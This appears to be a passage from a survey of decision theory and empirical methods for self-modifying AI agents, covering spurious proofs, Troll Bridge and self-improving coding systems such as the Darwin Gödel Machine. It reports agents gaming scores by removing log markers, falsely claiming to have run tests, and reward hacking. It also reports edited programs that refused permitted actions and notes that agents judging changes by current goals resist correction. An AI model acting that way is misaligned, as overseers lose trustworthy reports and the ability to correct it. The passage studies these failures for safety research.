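The result depends on how the agent searches for proofs. If it accepts any proof that settles both payoffs and tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But if the world is a long, complicated program that provably pays the same amounts, the honest proof has to work through that program, while a spurious one can bypass it, so the agent may well find the spurious one first. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the argument also requires the agent to know a good deal about its own search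 order. For example, it has to know that if "taking $10 pays $0" is provable, it will find that proof before a proof of any other payoff for the $10.

### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov's repair, called "playing chicken with the universe", adds a step before the comparison. For each action, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take that action, and if it finds one, it takes the action at once. If the agent's proof system is sound, it never finds such a proof, because taking the action would make the proven statement false.

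The clause blocks the spurious argument near its start. Even if S is provable, the agent takes the $5 only if the clause has not already determined the choice. To prove that the clause has not done so, the proof system would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

Some agents play chicken without a separate clause. One such agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the payoff it is considering. If it could prove that it would not take an action, it could prove that the action led to the best payoff, and so it would take the action after all. *Musings on Exploration* calls this an implicit exploration step. Benson-Tilsen proves that for simple agents that know their search order, starting with the highest payoff for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice.

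He is not fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge. He also leaves open the important question of whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep or delete the clause.

The rule offers no protection when the agent evaluates a program other than its own. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program whose entire code is "return Low", where the payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. A proof searcher used to work out what this program should return can prove that it never returns Medium. The searcher can therefore prove "if it returns Medium, the payoff is 3", and may recommend Medium.

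### Uncertainty about one's own choice

Playing chicken works because it keeps the agent from knowing its action in advance, and ordinary deliberation involves a milder form of this ignorance. Nesov (2010) observes in *Controlling Constant Programs* that an agent usually cannot infer its decision beforehand, although it can make statements about that decision true by deciding. Until it decides, it cannot derive a contradiction from either "I switch" or "I keep the old routine". Both look like possible worlds, and the agent can use the world's code to work out what happens in each. One of these worlds is impossible, but the comparison is sound as long as the agent cannot tell which.

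The uncertainty has to be of the right kind. A program may know its code perfectly but never be quite sure of its hardware, so one could let it give every action a small probability. This avoids 0/0 without making the answer sensible. Suppose the routing program is almost certain to keep the old routine. It gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a memory fault that makes it switch and also ruins its routes, for a value of −5 a day. It gives a probability of one in a million to switching for good reasons, for a value of 0.9. Then

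E[value | switch] = (0.0001 × (−5) + 0.000001 × 0.9) / 0.000101 ≈ −4.94

and the program keeps the old routine at 0.8. Nearly all of the −4.94 reflects what would cause the program to switch, and hardly any of it reflects what the new routine would do. Demski and Garrabrant, like Soares and Fallenstein, make this point with an agent that would take the better option only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits.

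### Occasional random exploration

An agent can get better estimates by sometimes taking each action at random and recording what happens. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore this way. Otherwise it can treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Exploration also matters for agents that use a logical inductor. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that the inductor's guarantees do not ensure that such an agent takes the $10. A trader can bet that taking the $10 would turn out badly. If the resulting price deters the agent, it never takes the $10, and the trader never has to pay. According to *density zero exploration*, the total amount of exploration must be infinite for such traders' losses to grow without limit. An agent that explores with probability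 2^−n on step n explores only once on average, however long it runs. With probability 1/n, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and the number keeps growing even though exploration takes up an ever smaller share of its time.

Trying every action is dangerous if some, such as a rewrite that erases the old code, cannot be undone. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) notes that an agent that tries everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. He prefers agents that experiment only when they judge the information worth the risk, but such agents may never test a good option that they wrongly believe to be disastrous.

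Random trials can also mislead, because they show what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer could not have predicted a single random theft, so it might go unpunished, but an agent that steals as a matter of policy would not get the job.

### Troll Bridge

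Demski (2019), in *Troll Bridge*, describes a harder problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the simplest version, this means that the agent's proof system, Peano arithmetic (PA), is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever action has the highest provable payoff, and it can reason like this:

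1. Suppose I cross, although PA proves that crossing pays −10.
2. My code lets me cross only if PA also proves that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that I do not cross. But I do cross, and PA can verify that by following my code. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay −10.

So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, crossing pays −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it, and the agent wades through the stream.

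Demski does not blame this agent for staying off the bridge, since it cannot prove that PA is consistent, but he objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode. The error is clearer with an agent that uses probabilities and a version of the chicken rule: it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and otherwise usually takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. If the agent put the risk of an explosion at 1%, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But much the same proof makes it certain that the bridge would explode, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

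Random exploration does not help if the troll counts it as a dumb reason to cross. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, and then stop crossing once it finds the argument.

The problem affects agents that reason logically about their own code and use proofs about their actions to decide what to do. It does not really affect an ordinary reinforcement learner, which estimates the value of actions from past rewards. The troll can punish every exploratory crossing and so stop such a learner from discovering that the bridge is safe. But a learner that starts with a high enough estimate for crossing keeps crossing. Demski uses the example to test theories of what "would" happen, and does not claim that such cases are common.

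In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, one reader finds the agent's reasoning sane, because an agent that crosses only after proving it safe must first prove its own consistency, which a consistent system cannot do. Demski grants that this may hold for the proof-based agent, but not for the one that can take a calculated risk. He compares the mistake to a chess player turning down a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player thinks that only poor players give up their queen, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate.

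The objection to the probabilistic agent's reasoning seems right to me.

However, agents of this type need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, and the troll exploits that rule.

### Theories of logical counterfactuals

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a computation returned a different output from the one it actually returns. A good theory of these claims would directly give the value of switching, without random trials or deliberate ignorance. Soares and Fallenstein examine two candidate theories and find neither satisfactory.

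One candidate adds a node for the agent's algorithm to the causal diagram, so that changing the algorithm's output changes the behaviour of every copy. This requires a way to recognise the same algorithm written in another programming language, and to handle programs that match the agent only 80% of the time or rely on a rough model of it. The other candidate searches for proofs of what follows from each choice. These proofs identify copies automatically, but the method gives no answer where nothing is provable, and it produces the bad advice for the program that always returns Low.

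Demski's 2021 proposal keeps separate conditional and counterfactual estimates for each action. He argues that the two should agree in real situations, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets it is sure to lose. But they may differ inside a hypothetical argument. On the troll's bridge, supposing there is a proof that crossing yields −10 would lower the conditional estimate but leave the counterfactual one at 10. The agent would still cross under that supposition, and for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge intact and the argument against crossing would fail. Demski acknowledges that he has not yet constructed a rule that makes the two estimates agree when they should.

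### When others respond to the code

In the examples so far, except those with the interviewer and the troll, the world responds only to what the agent does. In Newcomb's problem, it also responds to a prediction of what the agent will do. The agent can take a closed box alone or together with a box that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Nesov writes the game as a program in which the predictor's code looks nothing like the agent's but is known to give the same output. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because their contents are already fixed, and gets $1,000. An agent that recognizes that its choice also determines the predictor's output takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000.

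Programs that can read each other's source code create the same situation. Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Suppose a system's present code always defects. It is considering a replacement that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs of this type. The system's payoffs are:

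| The other program | Keep "always defect" | Switch to the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 2 |
| Reads the code and cooperates only if it can prove that the system will | 1 | 2 |

The 2 in the last row again comes from Löb's theorem, which costs one agent $5 here but lets two programs cooperate safely. If "both programs cooperate" is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem this makes it provable.

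The system does better by switching if it meets more programs that read its code than programs that always cooperate. It may not be able to tell from its own records whether this is so, because a program that reads its code has defected against the old version every time, just like one that always defects. A forecast that holds the other program's behaviour fixed would show no gain from switching.

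Two successors can have identical outputs and different payoffs. Suppose both always cooperate, but one has plain code and the other has code so scrambled that the reader runs out of time before proving anything about it. The plain version gets 2 and the scrambled one gets 0. *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* gives a human example in which a mother offers to pay for lunch if her child comes to find eating animals repulsive, and the mother can tell whether the change is genuine.

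The predictor does not have to be perfect. Against an opponent that matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Many decision theorists still defend defecting, even against an exact copy, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's. Soares and Fallenstein reply that someone writing the agent's code in advance would not want it to follow this advice.

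Causal decision theory partly supports their view. An agent that follows it and is about to be copied will rewrite itself to cooperate, because it expects a payoff of 2 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. Once the copy exists, the agent sees no reason to make that change.

This can lead an agent to reject a useful modification. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher has obtained an agent's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent still has time to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If the researcher can tell from the original code that the agent will make this change, the virus is never released and the agent loses nothing. But an agent using causal decision theory treats the researcher's prediction as independent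 of what it does now, so it concludes that the rewrite could only turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. If it were certain of being blackmailed, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

### When an outside process runs both versions

Most of these difficulties disappear if a separate process runs both versions and compares the results. Both options then occur, so nobody has to reason from a false assumption. A process that picks the higher of two scores also doesn't use proofs about its own choice, so a spurious proof can't affect what it picks. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the five-and-ten problem looks easy from outside for a similar reason, since whoever states it has already separated the agent from the world and can swap in a different agent.

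Benson-Tilsen notes that the same substitution works in theory. One can ask what payoff each possible policy receives instead of what payoff this agent would receive if it acted differently. This gives the right values as long as the payoff depends only on what the agent does. He wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves, so he does not use the substitution.

If others read the code, the outside process has to let them read the version it is testing. Suppose a rival firm has a copy of the old routing code and sends its vans wherever the parcel firm's will not be. During a week's trial of the new code, the rival would still be planning its routes around the old code. Once the rival got the new code, it would change its routes, and the trial's figures would no longer apply.

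## Testing modified versions and deciding which to keep

A process that runs two versions and keeps the better one needs trial tasks and a score instead of a proof. Suppose the parcel firm runs the new routine on 30 lists of holiday orders, drawn at random from the kind it will receive, and never gets the disastrous route. The firm can accept a failure rate of at most 9.6%. A routine that failed that often would have less than a 5% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure, so a small trial may justify the switch. It cannot show that the routine never fails, since a routine that fails on 1 list in 1,000 has a 74% chance of completing even 300 runs without a failure.

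Trial and error is older than the Gödel machine, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified and tested its own problem-solving rules, but it depended heavily on its user to remove the bad ones. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s automated this step by undoing self-modifications that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. It evaluates a change after the system has started using it, whereas more recent systems test each change before adopting it.

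### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. Each version is a coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and a scaffold that the agent can edit. The search starts with a single agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

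1. Choose a parent from the archive. Versions with high scores and few children so far have the best chance.
2. Give the parent a suggested improvement, based on a task it failed, and let it edit a copy of its own scaffold.
3. Run the resulting child on the benchmark.
4. Store the child and its score in the archive if the child can still edit code.

The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only the current best version would have discarded them.

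The designers also reported a version that gamed its score. Some agents claimed to have run software tests that they had never run, so the designers scored agents on avoiding this, using special markers in the agents' logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, without fixing the problem. The score was computed correctly but no longer measured what the designers wanted.

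### Judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin machine's method of choosing parents assumes that a version with a high score will probably have good children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is based on the finding that a version's own success rate poorly predicts how well its descendants do. For example, an agent might solve many of today's tasks but have code so tangled that every later edit breaks something.

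Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, give the measure that the Huxley machine uses instead. A version's clade is the version itself together with all its descendants, and its "clade metaproductivity" is

CMP(a) = S / (S + F)

where S and F are the numbers of tasks that the members of a's clade have passed and failed. Suppose version A has passed 45 of 100 tasks and its descendants 400 of 1,000, while version B has passed 40 of 100 and its descendants 550 of 1,000. A has the better score of its own, but its CMP is 445/1,100, or about 40%, against 590/1,100, or about 54%, for B. The Huxley machine would therefore usually choose B as the next parent. It applies Thompson sampling to the clades' success rates, so that clades with few results still get a turn.

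The machine chooses which version to return at the end by scoring each one on its own results, with a penalty for having few results. For each version, it starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, updates on the results, and takes a low percentile of the resulting distribution as the score. At the 5th percentile, a version that has passed 3 tasks out of 3 scores about 47%, and one that has passed 80 out of 100 scores about 73%.

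According to Iacob and colleagues, access to the exact CMP of every version would be enough to implement the original Gödel machine, as long as the standard of success stays fixed. The Huxley machine can only estimate CMP. A new version has no descendants, so its initial estimate is based only on its own results, the poor guide that CMP was meant to replace.

### Changing the editor and the judge

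The Darwin machine scores its agents on programming, and editing a scaffold is also programming, so skill at the tasks may carry over to self-modification. This is less plausible for an agent that reviews scientific papers. In HyperAgents, a later system, each version contains an agent that does the tasks and a meta-agent that edits the code of both. The system can therefore improve its editing procedure along with its performance in fields other than programming. In one task, agents design the reward for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search scores them on how well the robot learns to walk, and a separate test measures whether their method also teaches it to jump.

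None of these systems changes its own standard of success, but the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes part of its standard. It divides the search into epochs and uses one fixed evaluator, such as an agent that reviews code, during each. At the end of an epoch, a new evaluator can replace the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as patches that software projects accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the machine erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

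On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, the best agent from this search passed 82.1% of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a HyperAgents-style search with Huxley selection and fixed evaluation. But the system did not control the evaluators' fixed cases, the scoring code or the program that runs the search.

### Keeping a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation

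*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which the company Weco AI built to improve its own research agent. The agent edits code to raise a measurable score, for example by training a more accurate model. AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a version of the agent works on a set of tasks and sees a public score for each attempt. It then submits one solution per task, which AIDE² grades on data the version has never seen. The average of these grades is the version's hidden grade.

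In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions with their grades and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. The rewrite replaces that version only if its hidden grade is higher. Each version gets the same amount of money for each task, so a rewrite cannot get a higher grade by spending more.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted only two and four rewrites. Testing a rewrite takes far more resources than proposing one, which is a reason to look for ways to forecast the result.

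AIDE² compared 99 rewrites on the same tasks, with each grade hidden from the version under test but visible to the outer agent. Under this setup, a rewrite can be kept because of a lucky grade. If none of the 99 rewrites changed performance, and each grade had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest grade would exceed the true value by about 0.05 on average. Later rewrites would then be compared with that inflated grade, and one that really was 0.03 better would usually lose. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one noisy comparison can misdirect the rest of the search.

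They therefore tested the resulting versions on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final version matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four. However, the version accepted at step 47 did better than the final one on two of them, so the grade did not reliably identify the better of two strong versions.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, meaning gains in a score without gains in what the score is meant to measure. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The researchers then inserted these programs into the training of real neural networks to see how much of the speed-up survived. The first version hacked its score in 55% of cases, the final version in 32%, and the engineers' agent in 39%. There were only 38 cases, so the final version hacked its score in nine fewer cases than the first version and three fewer than the engineers'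 agent.

The final version also fixed a flaw in the hidden evaluation that made one task's scoring program crash if a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the flaw instead of exploiting it. Still, the repair means that a rewrite could affect how its own grade was calculated, as could the Darwin machine's version that removed the markers.

### When small errors of choice grow

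Mistakenly accepting a modified version matters more in a self-modifying system than in most kinds of testing, because that version may choose or build the next one. Whether such errors stay small depends on what is wrong with the version making the choice.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, start with a chooser that makes no errors. At each step, their agent picks an action and also the policy it will use at the next step. They prove that self-modification is harmless if

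- the agent's first policy is optimal by its own beliefs and utility function;
- the agent takes into account that a new policy will choose its later actions;
- it judges those actions by its current utility function, not by one it might adopt later;
- neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on the modifications themselves.

Every later policy then chooses actions as good, by the agent's original standards, as those of the first policy. The proof shows that if, at any step, a successor would act worse in some situation that might arise, choosing it would lower the agent's expected utility, so an optimal agent would choose something else.

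Without the second condition, the agent cannot distinguish a good successor from a bad one and may damage itself by accident. Without the third, it has a reason to change its goal. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Making the replacement is its best available action if it judges the future by the new function. If it judges by the old function, it will refuse, because its successor would no longer try to win. However, an agent that judges changes by its current goal will also resist its designers' attempts to correct that goal if it is badly specified.

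Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfect rationality. Their agents receive between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step and discount the future by a factor γ, so that a unit received t − 1 steps from now counts as γ^(t−1). With γ = 0.9, the most an agent can get from any point on is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Their results for an imperfection of size ε are:

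| Imperfection | Greatest expected loss from step t onwards | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices fall short of the best by up to ε | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at first, 10 from step 67 |
| Its utility function is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Its beliefs about the world are off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 at every step |

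An agent that discounts the future too heavily also has a limit on its loss that does not grow with time.

The exponential growth in the first row comes from discounting. An agent whose first choice may fall short by 0.01 can install a successor that works perfectly through step 66 and achieves nothing afterwards. The loss is 10 units when valued at step 67, but only 0.9^66 × 10, or about 0.0096, when valued at the first step, so the choice is within the permitted error. An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs does not do this, because it keeps choosing the successor that is best by those same beliefs, so its mistakes recur but do not compound.

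These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents deteriorate this way. If the agent's owners care as little about the distant future as its discounting implies, they lose at most 0.01. The danger is greater when the designers added discounting only to make the calculation manageable. Benchmarks can have a similar effect, since a test that ends after an hour does not measure what a version does in its second month.

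### An error budget for a whole series of tests

Test results vary by chance, so a benchmark sometimes makes a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose a system tries 20 useless changes and tests each one separately, with a 5% risk of approving it by mistake. The chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

and after 100 such changes it is over 99%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, control the risk for the entire series. The owner sets a total risk δ, and test number k gets a share of it, for example

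α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly approving a useless change, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below 5%. This holds even if the system uses earlier results to decide what to try next. A test uses up its allowance even if it rejects the change. Each test also needs fresh data, drawn after the system has settled on the candidate.

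This requires more testing. Suppose a change raises the average score by 5 points out of 100, and the owner wants a 90% chance of detecting it. By a formula in the paper, about 8,400 comparisons are enough at an error rate of 5%, and about 16,400 are enough at the rate allowed for the twentieth test. These numbers are for one simple type of test, and other types may need fewer. If the evidence per test is limited, good changes are less likely to pass. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected number of accepted changes is finite even if the tests go on forever.

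In one of their experiments, a program chose among settings for a numerical calculation, considering 40 proposed changes in each of 2,000 runs. When it adopted every change that looked better on eight trial tasks, it accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of the runs. With the error budget, it accepted none, and the average final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but this took almost nine times as many evaluations. With a plain 5% test for each change, the program also accepted no bad changes, needed fewer evaluations than with the error budget, and reached a slightly higher final success rate.

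In simulated searches with good, useless and harmful changes, the budget cut the share of runs that accepted a useless or harmful change from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect. It also rejected more good changes, and the final versions were worse than with the plain 5% test. The budget is therefore most attractive where accepting a single bad change would do serious harm, while a plain test may be better where most mistakes have no effect.

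A trial with an image classifier shows how a promising result can disappear on fresh data. In each round, the program trained three copies of the current model with different settings and picked the one that did best on a set of development images. On 25,000 fresh draws in the first round, the chosen copy was right and the current model wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times, so the program adopted the copy. In the second round, the best copy gained 0.43 percentage points on the development images. On fresh draws, however, it was right and the current model wrong 401 times, while the reverse happened 405 times, and the program kept the current model.

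The guarantee covers only the score the owner chose, and it assumes the system cannot alter the tests, the data or the record of how much risk it has used up. It does not limit how badly an accepted change can perform in rare situations. The parcel firm might accept a routine that scores better on average but still contains the holiday fault.

### When the system can reach too many versions

If a system has tried ten versions, a perfect score on 20 yes-or-no questions is good evidence that a version isn't just guessing. A version that guesses gets a perfect score about once in a million attempts, so a system that tries ten million versions can expect about ten perfect scores from guessing alone. A system that can see the tests may need only one edit to get a perfect score, because it can store the answers.

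Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give a general condition for when this becomes a problem. They consider all the prediction rules that a system could reach through its own edits and measure their variety by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples for which the rules can together produce every possible set of yes-or-no answers. For instance, rules that test whether a polynomial of degree d is positive have a VC dimension of d + 1. A system that may use degree 999 can therefore fit any yes-or-no answers to 1,000 different inputs, even random ones.

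Their theorem is that the system can still learn reliably from examples if and only if the set of all rules it can reach has finite VC dimension. "Reliably" means that some number of examples is enough to come close to the best reachable rule, whatever the source of the examples. If each edit adds a degree to the polynomial and improves the fit, every step can look like progress, but no number of examples is enough for the whole series, even with a better training method.

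Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. A new version must stay within a family of rules that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K. It must also beat the old one on n validation examples by more than 2ε, where ε is roughly

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

and δ is the accepted risk of error. With 10,000 examples and a risk of 5%, the required gain is about 7 percentage points if K is 10, and about 63 points if K is 1,000 (leaving out constant factors). A gain of 10 points on the same data would therefore be enough in the first case and far too small in the second.

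In return for this limit on variety, the system can reuse the same validation examples for any number of edits. Wu and colleagues instead allow unlimited variety but test every candidate on fresh data. When the set of reachable versions is unlimited, the guarantee no longer covers scores that the system has already used to choose its edits, though a fresh test of one fixed candidate is still useful. The theorem also describes the worst case over all possible data, so a system outside the limit may still learn well in practice.

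Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gates also need protection. A system that can edit the rule that approves its edits may have an incentive to relax that rule.

### Whether safe behaviour survives

A modified program can also pass every test and become unsafe later because the rules around it change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested this with programs that must check permissions before they act. Language models repeatedly edited the programs, usually to make them more efficient. In one example, the original program checks the user's permission before every action. A more efficient version stores the result and checks again only when the user's access token gets a new version number. Both pass all the tests. Then the service introduces delegated permission, which somebody else can withdraw without changing the token. The more efficient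 program keeps acting after the permission is withdrawn.

In an experiment with 72 series of edits, every program had to pass the full set of tests for four generations before the researchers introduced a change of this sort. After the change, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe, while the original programs still worked correctly. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to refuse permitted actions, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

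Zhang and colleagues then tested which programs a search would keep using. They combined an open-source search program with functions taken directly from the Darwin Gödel Machine for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. When the search relied on scores from before the change, it kept using the same unsafe programs up to the hundredth edit in 22 of 48 series. In all 22, the archive already contained a correct program. When the search updated its scores, it chose correct programs in all 48 series on the original tests. For a similar reason, the Red Queen machine erases old scores when it replaces an evaluator.

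The choice of which programs to recheck also mattered. In the 72 series, when the search rechecked only the parents for the next edits, 22 unsafe programs remained in use. When it rechecked only the programs in use, none of those were unsafe on the original tests, although some of the parents still were.

Failures can also last without any change in the rules. Many searches keep the current version if every proposed replacement fails. This is sensible when the current version works, but it leaves a faulty program running if that version has failed too. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with returning to the original program, using the same faulty programs and proposals. In the 14 cases where the current version and every proposal failed, returning to the original restored safety in all of them, while keeping the current version restored it in none. The original is a safe choice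 only if it passes the current tests, and the system has to pause if no version passes.

The results also depended on which version the models edited. When they edited the current version for six generations, 14 of the 42 faulty programs were left unsafe, compared with one of the same 42 when they edited the original. Qwen3 Coder accounted for most of the difference.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of selecting programs on task scores alone, because the editing models were always told the full safety requirements. The closest evidence comes from tasks about user consent, where programs faced only a limited set of tests until the fourth generation, and safety fell during that time. Full testing then helped, but only a third of the programs were safe at the end when each edit started from the latest version, compared with 90% when edits started from the original.

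Across all the task types, searches that used the full tests from the start ended with correct programs that still needed over 43% fewer resources to run, not counting those used for testing. After 60 edits with updated scores, all 48 programs passed the original tests, but 3 were unsafe on new combinations of the same kinds of events, which those tests had not covered.

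## Forecasting the effect of a change before running it

Testing every proposed change wastes effort when most of them fail. AIDE², for example, tested 99 rewrites to find seven worth keeping. A system can instead try to predict how a new change will perform from its record of past changes and their results, without running the new version or proving anything about its code.

### Learning from past upgrades

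Bill Hibbard's 2014 paper *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* describes an agent that has too little computing power to find the best action exactly, so it approximates. More computing power would improve its approximations, but the agent doesn't have enough to simulate a better-equipped version of itself and find out by how much.

Hibbard's agent therefore looks back. At each step t, it gives every past action a value based on what it has earned since:

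value of the action at step i = [Σ γ^(j−i) · uⱼ] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

where the sum runs over the steps j from i to t, uⱼ is the utility at step j, and γ is the discount factor. The division scales a short record up to what it would be worth if it continued forever. Suppose the routing program bought a second processor three days ago and has since earned 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 0.8 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.339. Dividing by 0.271 gives 8.63, the value of earning a steady 0.863 a day.

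The agent adds these values to its observations and looks for a short program that predicts both. It uses this program to predict the value of each possible next action, then takes the action with the highest expected value. It looks no further ahead, so it needs no assumptions about its later versions.

Hibbard compares this to the known relation between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and how well it plays, which can be used to predict an improved program's rating before anyone builds it. In an email exchange with Hibbard (2015), Fallenstein gave another example, an agent whose average score has risen each time it upgraded its hardware. A model far too small to simulate the world could still learn this pattern and predict a higher score after the next upgrade. Hibbard replied that the agent could also learn when to act at random, which would help if other agents were trying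 to predict it.

A second processor is much like the first, but a new planning routine may be unlike anything in the record. Scaling up the results from three ordinary days after a rewrite can also mislead, because those days contain no information about holidays.

### Predicting an edit's results task by task

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a forecasting program, the Improvement Dynamics Model, to HyperAgents. The forecaster consists of editable code and instructions around a language model with fixed weights, and all branches of the search share it. Each generation goes as follows:

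1. The search picks a parent from the archive, and the parent's meta-agent drafts a change to the code.
2. The forecaster reads the draft, the parent's code, the parent's result on each task, and the archive of earlier versions. For each coding task, it gives probabilities for four outcomes: the new version's patch passes the tests, the patch fails them, the run does not finish, or the run finishes without a patch.
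3. The average probability of passing is the predicted score. The system subtracts the amount by which the forecaster has overestimated scores so far. If the result is below the parent's actual score, the meta-agent sees the forecast and may revise the draft once.
4. The forecaster makes a new forecast for a revised draft. The system then tests the new version, however bad the forecast is.

For example, if the parent scored 40%, the predicted score is 45% and the usual overestimate is 10 points, the corrected forecast is 35%. That is below the parent's score, so the meta-agent gets a chance to revise. Predicting the outcomes separately helps because a wrong patch and a missing one both score zero but need different repairs. In one case, a draft had broken the syntax of a Python file, and the forecaster gave an 88% probability that every task would end unfinished. The meta-agent repaired the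 file, and the new version solved 11 tasks. An ordinary syntax check would have found this error with less computation.

The forecaster predicts other quantities for other kinds of task. For instance, when the agents design rewards for training a simulated robot, it predicts the chance that the reward program is unusable and how well the robot will do if the program is usable.

Every five generations, the meta-agent also edits the forecaster, using the record of earlier forecasts and results. The old forecaster stays in use for the next five generations. The system then compares the two forecasters on the five changes made in that period, and the new one gets only the information available before each test. The new forecaster replaces the old one if its error on individual tasks is lower and its error on overall scores, after subtracting its average bias, is no higher.

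Xie and colleagues ran five searches of 40 generations with the forecaster and five with plain HyperAgents. On 166 coding tasks that the searches had not used, the initial agent solved 16.27%. The median improvement was 13.25 percentage points with the forecaster and 5.42 points without it. But the searches with the forecaster used on average 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that language models read and write. To account for this, Xie and colleagues averaged the best score so far over the course of each search. By this measure, the forecaster's median advantage was 46% for equal numbers of generations and 10.9% for equal numbers of tokens.

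Some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the draft, with or without a forecast. When the meta-agent reconsidered every draft without a forecast in a control experiment, the median success rate of new versions on ten preliminary tasks rose from 17% to 29.25%. The rate was 29.5% when it used forecasts for selected drafts, and 36.5% when it revised every draft with a forecast. Over the whole search, selective forecasting beat reconsideration without forecasts by 4.4 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 9.3. Five runs are too few to establish that the forecasts themselves helped.

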